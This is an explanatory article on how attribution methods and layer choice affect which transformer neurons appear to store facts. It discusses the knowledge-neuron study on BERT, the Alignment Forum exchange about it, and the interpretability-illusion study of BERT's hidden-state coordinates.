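# How the attribution method and the choice of layer change which neurons appear to store knowledge in transformers

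## What a neuron is in a transformer, and what attribution measures

A transformer is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for a given place in the text, a probability for every token that could appear there. Almost all current language models are transformers. After training on enough text, such a model completes "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin", although nobody entered the fact by hand. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must somehow contain it. To find out where, researchers often score every neuron, a small unit inside the network, for its contribution to the right answer and say that the highest-scoring neurons store the fact. Two teams can study the same fact in the same model and still find different neurons, because the result depends on how they compute the score and which part of the network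 they examine.

### Inside one block

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented the model that many studies of stored facts have since used. Its smaller version, BERT-base, is a stack of 12 blocks. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the hidden state, which passes from block to block. Each number is a hidden-state coordinate. A block changes the hidden state in two steps.

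Attention comes first. For each position, it computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the hidden states at all positions, with larger weights where two positions match by a learned measure. The block adds the result to the hidden state at that position. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything about "Ireland" that reaches the position of the blank gets there through this step.

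The feed-forward network, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), comes next. It processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position but different weights in each block. The block also adds the MLP's output to the hidden state. BERT rescales the hidden state after each addition. Most newer models rescale before each step instead, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

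Without the rescaling and some constant terms, the feed-forward network is short enough to write on one line. In the notation of Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), whose *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* gave the scoring procedure its best-known form, it is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(H) = \mathrm{gelu}(HW_1)\,W_2$$

Here $H$ is the incoming vector of 768 numbers. Multiplying it by the matrix $W_1$ gives 3,072 numbers. The function gelu is then applied to each of these separately, leaving large positive numbers nearly unchanged and taking large negative ones to nearly zero. Multiplying the 3,072 results by the matrix $W_2$ gives 768 numbers again, which the model adds to the hidden state.

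The MLP neurons are the 3,072 numbers between gelu and $W_2$. A neuron's value on a particular text is its activation, and each neuron has a separate activation at every token position. BERT-base has 12 blocks and therefore 36,864 MLP neurons. Some papers also call hidden-state coordinates neurons. Ferrando and colleagues, with good reason, reserve the word for values that come straight out of an elementwise nonlinearity (a curved function such as gelu that acts on each number by itself).

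### Why the nonlinearity makes neurons natural units

Suppose the feed-forward network had no gelu and computed $xW_1W_2$. We could apply any rotation $O$ to the middle vector and undo it in the next matrix without changing the output, since $xW_1O\,O^{-1}W_2 = xW_1W_2$. It would then be pointless to ask what the 57th number in the middle vector means, because an equivalent network exists in which that number is different.

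Rotating a vector before an elementwise nonlinearity and rotating it back afterward generally changes the result. For example, ReLU, a simpler relative of gelu that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the computation depends on the neuron axes, researchers call the neurons a privileged basis. This makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own, but does not guarantee it.

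Hidden-state coordinates, by contrast, are arbitrary in theory. Every component that reads the hidden state or adds to it does so through a full matrix, so one could rotate the whole hidden state, adjust the matrices and keep the same model. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 hidden-state coordinates took on extreme values. When they trained versions of the model with random rotations between the hidden state and the computations, the extreme values vanished from the hidden state and performance stayed the same. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. So a single hidden-state coordinate can stand out even though the model would work just as well if it did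 not.

The choice of unit has large practical effects. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that suffice for subject-verb agreement ("the parents *are*"). Matching the performance of a set of MLP neurons took about 100 times as many coordinates of the MLP output, even though the scoring method was the same and only one matrix multiplication separates the two.

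Whether each neuron has a single meaning is a separate, unsettled question. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, treating positive and negative activations separately. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

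### The feed-forward network as a memory

The same formula can be split up neuron by neuron:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i n_i\,v_i, \qquad n_i = \mathrm{gelu}(x \cdot k_i)$$

Each neuron $i$ has two weight vectors, a key $k_i$, which is a column of $W_1$, and a value $v_i$, which is a row of $W_2$. The activation $n_i$ is large when the incoming hidden state aligns with $k_i$, and the network adds $v_i$ to the hidden state in proportion to $n_i$. On this reading, the key matches a pattern in the text and the value supplies what should follow. In the Irish example, we might hope to find a neuron whose key matches "capital of Ireland" and whose value raises the probability of "Dublin".

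Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested how far this picture holds in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Their model had 16 layers, numbered from 1, with 4,096 neurons each. For each of 160 randomly sampled neurons, they took the 25 text beginnings from the training data that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. A neuron in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. Neurons in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to surface patterns such as a shared last word, while topic patterns became more common from layer 10 upward.

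The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix to find the token with the highest score. They then checked whether this token came next in the example that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004% but still low. The near-zero rate in lower layers is hard to interpret because they assumed that all layers use the same coordinates as the output, which they themselves call naive.

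The key-value reading also does not imply one neuron per fact. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's highest-scoring token was not the highest-scoring token of any single neuron in it. "Memory" describes the form of the sum, and measurement is needed to determine what any given term in it contributes to an answer.

### Prompts and predictions

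Researchers usually test a model with a cloze prompt, a sentence with a blank that has a definite answer, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". This format suits BERT, which Devlin and colleagues trained by selecting 15% of the tokens at random, hiding most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. BERT's answer comes from the final hidden state at the position of the blank. GPT models are trained to predict the next token. Their attention can only draw on earlier positions, and the answer comes from the final hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so the blank has to be at the end. In both cases, a final matrix turns the hidden state into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Researchers normally try to explain the probability or the logit of "Dublin".

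### From ablation to gradients

Attribution means dividing up responsibility for an output among the parts that produced it. An attribution score is the number a part receives.

The most direct way to get an attribution score is ablation, which means overwriting a neuron's activation, running the rest of the model, and measuring how far the probability of "Dublin" drops. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. The two can give different scores. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros may push the network into states that never occur in normal use, in which case the drop reflects the disruption as much as the neuron's role.

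Researchers can also ablate neurons in groups, which gives a rough idea of how many matter at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one large model on every pass, and its prediction error (the loss) rose by only 2.9%. That model is unusual in that only selected groups of its neurons run on each token. For *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 models and found that conventional ones needed far more of their neurons. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5% on each token, and the smallest 37.9%. A list of four or five neurons for a fact therefore includes only a very small fraction of the neurons in use.

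Ablating neurons one at a time is slow, since BERT-base needs 36,864 runs to cover every neuron at one position for one prompt. Gradients are much faster to compute because one backward pass yields them for all neurons. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the output, such as the probability of "Dublin", changes when the neuron's activation changes very slightly. Multiplying this gradient by the activation estimates the neuron's contribution, and the estimate would be exact if the model were linear.

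### Saturation and integrated gradients

Because the model is not linear, the gradient estimate can fail completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ it is saturated, meaning that a small change in $x$ no longer changes the output. The gradient there is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit, even though the output depends only on $x$.

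Language models saturate on the facts researchers want to study, which are those the model predicts correctly and with high probability. The derivative of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Gradients through that logit therefore shrink about 25-fold as the probability of "Dublin" rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

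Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients (IG), collects the gradient over the whole way from a reference point to the actual input. They defined it for the inputs of a network, such as pixels or word vectors. For a function $F$, an input $x$ and a reference point $x'$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

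As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that input $i$ travels. In the example, with 0 as the reference point, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the full change in the output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

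The result is no accident of the example. IG satisfies the completeness axiom:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores add up exactly to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the reference point. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the reference point for images and a vector of zeros for text. They recommend checking that the output for the reference point is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output for the input.

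Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so IG attributes the whole change to it. Switching the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders attributes half to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". They proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, every proof that singles out IG fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Applying IG to neurons inside the network, as *A Rigorous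 Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) and others do, reopens the question of which values to vary and which to hold fixed.

### Influence and storage

Even with a flawless attribution method, a high score for "Dublin" shows only that the neuron's activation raised the probability of that answer on this prompt, relative to the chosen reference point. Whether the neuron stores the fact depends on its weights, because an activation exists only while the model processes a text. If the neuron does store it, the information that links Ireland to Dublin must be in the weights of its key and value.

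A neuron can influence an answer without storing the fact behind it. For example, a neuron that is active on any question about a capital, and whose value promotes city names in general, would make "Dublin" more likely without holding anything about Ireland. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a real neuron in a Llama model that promotes the token "John" both on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It would get a high attribution score for both facts, but it is much less plausible that it stores either.

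Conversely, if two neurons each supply "Dublin" and one is enough, ablating either alone changes little, so both look unimportant. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, covers methods that train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model may still contain an answer it no longer gives.

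An analyst who wants a list of neurons for "Dublin" has to settle, before any question of storage comes up:

- which units to score: MLP neurons, hidden-state coordinates, or something larger;
- which score to use, for instance an ablation effect, a plain gradient or IG;
- for IG, which path to follow, and whether the units move singly or together;
- which reference point to start from: zero, an average, or the activation on some other prompt;
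- where to cut off the ranking;
- which prompts to use, and how many wordings of the same fact;
- which layers to search;
- at which token position to read the activations.

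## How the 2021 knowledge-neuron study chose its neurons

Dai and colleagues made all of these choices for BERT-base-cased, the version of BERT-base that distinguishes uppercase from lowercase letters. They released their study in April 2021 and published a revised version in May 2022 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. For each fact, their procedure selects a few MLP neurons, which they call the fact's knowledge neurons.

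### From a fact to its prompts

A fact in the study is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as ⟨Ireland, capital, Dublin⟩. Dai and colleagues put the head entity and the relation into a cloze prompt and left the tail entity as the blank to fill. For simplicity, they used only single-word blanks.

The study's prompts come from PARAREL, a collection of paraphrased sentence patterns. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built it for *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) to test whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes, for example from "Homeland originally aired on ___" to "Homeland premiered on ___". They started with one existing pattern per relation and added the correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both entities of a known fact,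 and wrote further patterns themselves. Two more experts checked the results. PARAREL has 328 patterns for 38 relations, with between 2 and 20 per relation.

Dai and colleagues dropped the relations with fewer than four patterns, leaving 34 relations and 27,738 facts. The average they give, 8.63 patterns per relation, is for all 38 original relations (328 patterns divided by 38). The four dropped relations had two or three patterns each, so the average for the other 34 must be at least 9.3.

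BERT gets many of these facts wrong. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-base gave the right answer to at least one wording for only 63.0% of facts, averaged over relations, even though they made the task easier by letting it choose only among the possible answers for each relation. With the original wording alone, it was right 45.8% of the time. Accuracy also varies greatly between relations. In the first version of their paper, Dai and colleagues report 43.33% for people's citizenship, but only 2.62% for places of birth and 1.09% for occupations.

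The procedure can be run even when BERT gets the fact wrong, because the researcher supplies the correct answer. So for many of the 27,738 facts, the "knowledge neurons" probably raise the probability of a word BERT would not have chosen.

### The score

To score a neuron, Dai and colleagues first treat the probability of the correct answer as a function of that neuron's activation. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and a prompt $x$ with correct answer $y^*$, they define

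$$P_x(\hat w_i^{(l)}) = p\big(y^* \mid x,\; w_i^{(l)} = \hat w_i^{(l)}\big)$$

In words, this is the probability of $y^*$ after one overwrites the neuron's activation with the value $\hat w_i^{(l)}$ and lets the rest of the model run from there. If $\bar w_i^{(l)}$ is the activation that the neuron actually has on the prompt, its attribution score (equation 5 in the paper) is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \bar w_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\,\bar w_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\,d\alpha$$

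This is the formula for integrated gradients, with a single neuron in place of the network's inputs and zero as the reference point. The other neurons in the layer keep their actual values.

In practice, they replace the integral with a sum over $m = 20$ steps:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Attr}}(w_i^{(l)}) = \frac{\bar w_i^{(l)}}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P_x\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\,\bar w_i^{(l)}\big)}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}$$

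Three of the researchers had already used this kind of score on BERT's attention weights in *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020). They started from zero and used 20 steps there too, because they found that this worked well in practice.

Equation 5 simplifies considerably if we take it exactly as written. Only one neuron moves, so by the completeness axiom its score is the whole difference in output between the two ends:

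$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = P_x(\bar w_i^{(l)}) - P_x(0)$$

Apart from the small error of using 20 steps, the score therefore equals the effect of zero ablation on that neuron alone.

Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the position of the blank, so each prompt had 36,864 candidates. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above a threshold. They then narrowed these to the neurons that enough of the fact's prompts had in common, adjusting how many prompts were required until the lists averaged between two and five neurons. Most of these neurons were in the upper layers.

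Researchers still use the score on newer models. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used it to look for neurons that help large language models spell out words character by character. The paper computed the score in the same way but kept the top 1% of neurons for each character position, far more than four or five.

### Integrated gradients against raw activation

In the ACL version, Dai and colleagues compare their score with a much simpler one, the neuron's activation on the prompt:

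$$\mathrm{Attr}_{\mathrm{base}}(w_i^{(l)}) = \bar w_i^{(l)}$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" justifies using activations as a baseline score by an analogy with attention. Activations weight the value vectors in a feed-forward network much as attention weights do in an attention step. Researchers often treat attention weights as a rough measure of importance, so activations seemed a reasonable baseline. The activation and integrated-gradients scores went through the same later steps, with the cut-offs tuned to the same target number of neurons.

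| | Integrated gradients | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in correct probability after setting the neurons to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in correct probability after doubling the neurons | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on web texts with both entities | 0.485 | 2.472 |
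| Average activation on web texts found by head entity only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Average activation on random prompts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The lists are about equally long because of the tuning. This makes the other comparisons fairer, since neither method can do better simply by selecting more neurons.

Two facts of different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, share almost no neurons when integrated gradients selects them, but nearly half when raw activation does. Dai and colleagues conclude that their method, integrated gradients, finds neurons that are more exclusive to a fact.

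Raw activation was unlikely to do well here because it does not depend on the answer. For "The capital of Ireland is ___", it gives the same ranking of neurons whether we are looking for the source of "Dublin" or of "Paris". A neuron that is strongly active on most texts will rank high for almost every fact. Integrated gradients instead measures a neuron's effect on the probability of one particular answer.

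Even integrated gradients selects some neurons that are not specific to one fact. Two facts of the same relation share an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, so some of the neurons listed for Ireland's capital probably relate to capitals in general. The low overlap between relations may not carry over to other settings. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reran the method on 20 prompts in a single layer of a language model. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, and setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points.

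The table's percentages for zeroing and doubling are relative changes in the probability BERT gives the correct answer. A fall of 29.03% takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, or 0.010 to about 0.007. Averaging these changes gives equal weight to facts that BERT gets right and facts for which it gives the correct answer almost no chance.

The zeroing test strongly favors integrated gradients. If equation 5 equals the effect of setting one neuron to zero, the method selects neurons that lower the probability of the correct answer when zeroed, and the test then checks for the same drop. The test still adds some information because it zeroes several neurons at once, and their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. But we would expect integrated gradients to do much better on this test than a score that doesn't depend on the answer.

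Doubling the neurons' activations is a somewhat more independent test, since the score uses only activations up to the actual value. Doubling raised the probability of the correct answer by 31.17% for the neurons chosen by integrated gradients, but slightly lowered it for those chosen by raw activation. So the effect of the first group continues in the same direction beyond the range the method measured.

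Independent programmers repeated the zeroing and doubling experiments from the study's first version on BERT-base-uncased and published their code and results in the *knowledge neurons* repository. Their results were broadly similar, but zeroing a fact's neurons had a somewhat larger effect on supposedly unrelated facts. They suspected that they had sometimes picked an "unrelated" fact with the same relation, or even the same fact under another identifier. The replication supports the basic effect but does not test the comparison between scores, because it used only integrated gradients. Trying other attribution methods is still on the repository's to-do list.

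Dai and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons respond to facts in ordinary writing. For each fact, they used Bing to collect up to ten texts containing both the head and tail entities, assuming that such texts tend to express the fact. They then masked the tail entity. For a first control group, they collected up to ten texts per fact by searching for the head entity only, and masked random words. A second control group consisted of randomly sampled prompts.

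The neurons chosen by integrated gradients were much more active on the texts with both entities (0.485) than on either control group (0.019 and −0.018). The neurons chosen by raw activation averaged 2.472 on the texts with both entities and 2.312 and 2.244 on the control groups. Their activation was high on all three kinds of text, as expected of neurons selected for being active. It was still 0.16 to 0.23 higher on the texts with both entities, which is a third to a half of the difference for integrated gradients (0.47 to 0.50). Dai and colleagues' conclusion that these neurons cannot distinguish the three kinds of text is therefore a little too strong.

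The control groups also differ from the main group in ways other than whether the text expresses the fact. In the main group, the blank always replaces a tail entity, such as a city or a language, while in the first control group it can replace any word, including "of" or "the". A neuron that responds whenever a city name belongs in the blank would produce much the same pattern, even if it had no specific connection to Dublin.

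Some examples in the first version of the paper are harder to explain this way, because the masked word stays the same. For ⟨Solomon Islands, official language, English⟩, the method selected five neurons, all in the upper half of the network. Among texts that mention both the Solomon Islands and English, the highest value was 11.08, for a sentence stating that English is the official language. The two lowest were 0.24, for a text about teaching English there, and −0.50, for one about Solomon Islands Pijin. Dai and colleagues call these values average activations, but gelu never returns a value below about −0.17, so they may be sums over the five neurons or values from before gelu.

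### The exchange on the Alignment Forum

In May 2021, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote about the study's first version on the Alignment Forum. He called it probably the most exciting machine learning paper of the year so far, and described integrated gradients as a "well-justified" method that reliably identifies knowledge neurons.

Hubinger did not explain the justification and instead referred readers to *Self-Attention Attribution*. But Arora and colleagues point out that versions of integrated gradients devised for internal units do not necessarily satisfy the original axioms.

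Hubinger was most impressed that Dai and colleagues could change BERT's answers by editing the weights of a few selected neurons. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from the neurons' value vectors and added the vector for the new one. In one example, editing five neurons changed BERT's completion of "The official language of Haiti is ___" from "English" to "French".

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied with a long list of doubts. Several concern whether the neurons hold the fact at all:

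- Removing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by only about 40% in the first version, so the model must still have had much of the knowledge.
- Removing them also lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4%, which Christiano thought was a lot for about six neurons.
- The increase after amplifying the neurons is what one would expect of any neurons with a large gradient on those prompts, whether or not they retrieve knowledge.
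- It is unsurprising that texts containing "Azerbaijan", "Baku" and "capital" activate a neuron more than texts containing only the two names, if the method selected the neuron for responding to all three.
- The paper showed only three edited facts. All three edits replaced a wrong answer with the right one, to which the model had probably already given a substantial probability.

Hubinger accepted much of this and called Christiano's skepticism reasonable in a note he added to the post, but he maintained that finding even the first 40% of where a fact is stored would be progress.

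Christiano also doubted that the attribution method matters much for finding these neurons, and saw no evidence in the paper that it does. Christiano suggested that any reasonable method would probably work, and that searching directly for neurons whose removal causes bad behavior would probably work even better. On this view, attribution is a slightly noisy way of doing the direct search.

Christiano was almost certainly commenting on a version of the paper without the comparison with raw activation, which might look like an answer to this point. The comparison appears to have been added in the revised paper. Dai and colleagues do not mention it in the summary of findings at the end of the first version, and Christiano, who went through the results in detail, is unlikely to have missed a direct test of the point.

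The comparison proves that the choice of score can matter. With the same model, the same prompts and lists of about the same length, raw activation selects neurons that overlap heavily between unrelated facts and have little effect on the answer. This contradicts Christiano if the claim was that every score would give the same list.

But Christiano was writing about reasonable methods, and a score that doesn't depend on the answer is a weak candidate for one. A fairer test would compare integrated gradients with other scores that measure an effect on the answer, such as the gradient multiplied by the activation. Dai and colleagues described this kind of product as a reasonable starting point for attribution in the first version of their paper, but they did not use it as the comparison score in the revised version. Their results therefore don't show whether two reasonable scores would select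 the same neurons.

If Christiano's direct search removed neurons one at a time by setting them to zero, it would give the same ranking as equation 5 taken literally, apart from the error of the 20-step sum. Agreement between the two would follow from the arithmetic, so it would not independently confirm the list. A search over groups of neurons could give a different result, because it could find neurons that compensate for each other's removal.

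Another reader of Hubinger's post also suggested that the choice of method, along with the choice of layer, might explain why a different study of BERT had found neurons with much less stable meanings. That study's findings included quick looks at layers 2 and 7.

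## What was found about layers 2 and 7 of BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, reported that single units in BERT's last layer can seem to have a clear meaning until they are tested on a different collection of texts. They added, in one sentence, that an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same for earlier layers, but they gave no numbers for either. The claim about earlier layers therefore depends mainly on the full experiment, which they ran on the last layer.

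### One coordinate with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT-base-uncased without further training. BERT puts a marker, the classification token, in front of every text. For each of 624,712 sentences, they kept the final hidden state at this marker, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. They call each of the 768 numbers in this state a neuron, but these are hidden-state coordinates, not MLP neurons.

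The sentences came from four corpora: 164,246 from the question-and-answer website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. To find out what a coordinate responds to, the team sorted each corpus by the coordinate's value and read the top ten sentences.

The main example is coordinate 221. On Quora, its top sentences included questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" and "Mad World". This suggests a coordinate for song titles, or perhaps for questions with that wording. In the question-answering passages, several of the top sentences opened with a date, including one about Everton's plans for a new stadium and another about a pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of containers: a document from a briefcase, a business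 card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat.

Someone with only one of these corpora would have had a reasonable label for the coordinate and no reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and stress that coordinate 221 is not special.

### How often people saw a pattern

To measure how common the illusion is, the team had two annotators look for patterns in each set of ten sentences. A set held the top sentences for a randomly chosen coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mix of all 768 coordinates), or random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

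| | Coordinates | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets judged | 25 | 33 | 29 |
| Both annotators saw a pattern | 80% | 82% | 14% |
| Neither saw a pattern | 12% | 0% | 48% |
| Annotators disagreed | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Sentences fitting the pattern, when there was one | 6.80 | 6.89 | 5.05 |

The top sentences clearly have more in common than random ones do. But random directions gave patterns as often as coordinates did, and equally strong ones. This fits the theoretical point that the axes of the hidden state are arbitrary. So a pattern in a coordinate's top sentences is no evidence that the model uses that coordinate for anything in particular.

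Across the four corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate. This average is less reliable than the percentages. The paper gives the number of neurons as 25, but that is the sum of the counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6), so each of the 25 must be one set from one corpus. Twenty-five sets would cover all four corpora for only six coordinates. The annotators' individual totals suggest that there were some further sets, but the average is still probably based on few coordinates. Annotators could also record several patterns for one set, so some of the 2.5 patterns may come from the same corpus.

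### Three proposed causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the corpora, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

The four corpora occupy different regions of the 768-dimensional space. They form separate clusters on a two-dimensional map, and a simple linear classifier can tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus. When two corpora were compared on the same coordinate, the values of their top ten sentences covered overlapping ranges in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus had a higher value than every top sentence from the other. Some of the conflicting labels may therefore come from comparing very strong responses with moderate ones.

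This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The team suggests that they result from local coherence. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in a given direction tend to resemble each other. That would explain why random directions work as well as coordinates.

They tested the idea by comparing two sets of similarities. One set holds the similarities among a direction's top ten sentences, and the other holds the similarities between each of these sentences and its ten nearest neighbors in the full space. If the pattern is just a local cluster, the two distributions should look alike. Their locality score measures the overlap between the two histograms $h_1$ and $h_2$:

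$$L(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\sum_i \min\big(h_1(i), h_2(i)\big)}{\sum_i \max\big(h_1(i), h_2(i)\big)}$$

A score of 1 means identical histograms, and 0 means no overlap. Directions with a pattern averaged 0.026 and directions without one averaged 0.010, both close to zero. The difference is statistically significant overall (p = 0.0004), but not at the usual 5% level in the two Wikipedia-based corpora taken alone. The conclusion that the patterns come primarily from local geometry is plausible, but these scores are not enough to establish it.

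A few unusual sentences also rank among the top ten for many coordinates. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 coordinates. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others fill 48% of all top-ten places. Coordinate 221's song questions have similar nested quotation marks, so their values may be high partly because they are unusual sentences rather than because they are about songs. Unusual sentences don't fully explain the illusion, however, since it persisted when the team removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences.

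The last cause is the annotators themselves, since the six recorded between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger on a larger scale, where many popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The random sentence sets in the BERT study guard against the crudest version of this mistake, but running the same test on an untrained BERT would have been a useful further check.

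### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

None of this means that directions in BERT's hidden state never have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the model could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction along which mathematical sentences become more common, wherever one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction too, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
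- A local concept is only a cluster. Mathematical sentences lie near each other, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

To look for the first two, the team split each corpus into five equal groups by a coordinate's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. If the groups were in random order, a coordinate-word pair would pass this test with a probability of 2/5!, or 1.7%. Between 22.7% and 29.6% of pairs passed in a single corpus, and 1.9% passed in all four. The 1.7% chance rate applies to only one corpus. If the order were random in each, a pair would pass in all four about once in 13 million times.

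So some directions have a meaning that holds across all four corpora, although a weak but consistent trend is enough to pass this test. The quotation mark passes for the most coordinates, 125, followed by "can", "is" and "are". A much larger share of word-coordinate pairs pass in only one or two corpora, which is the evidence for dataset-level concepts.

### What the remark covers

At the end of their annotation results, Bolukbasi and colleagues write that, based on "an informal investigation" of layers 2 and 7, "we believe the illusion ...". They number layers from 1, since they call the last one layer 12. They say a full analysis is outside the paper's scope, and their conclusion lists BERT's earlier layers among the settings where a replication would be interesting.

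The paper does not report how many coordinates were examined in layers 2 and 7, which corpora were used, or whether anyone judged the sentences blind. The coordinates presumably come from the hidden state at the classification token, as in the rest of the paper. If so, the remark is weak evidence that the illusion also occurs outside the last layer. It does not indicate which of the two layers has the stronger illusion, and it does not concern the MLP neurons in either.

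It also provides no direct evidence about where BERT stores facts, because the study used no gradients or cloze prompts and never measured how a coordinate affects BERT's answers.

If the illusion depends on the corpora lying in separate regions, a linear classifier should also be able to distinguish them using the hidden states of layers 2 and 7. This part of the explanation would be easy to check, but the paper reports the classifier result only for the last layer.

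### Four explanations for a disagreement

The reader who brought up this study under Hubinger's post did not think that it contradicted Dai and colleagues outright. Still, one paper described units whose meaning changes with the texts, and the other described neurons that respond to particular facts. The reader suggested four explanations, from most to least plausible:

1. Knowledge neurons are more specialized than the average neuron.
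2. The choice of dataset matters, because the PARAREL prompts isolate relations in a way that ordinary texts do not.
3. The attribution method matters.
4. The choice of layer matters.

Specialization is a sensible first guess because Dai and colleagues kept about four neurons out of 36,864 for each fact, while Bolukbasi and colleagues picked their coordinates at random. The BERT study offers little support for the idea that all knowledge neurons are global concept directions, because the words with the most global directions are mainly grammatical. But the study only included words that appear at least 100 times in every corpus, which probably excludes most of the names that facts are about.

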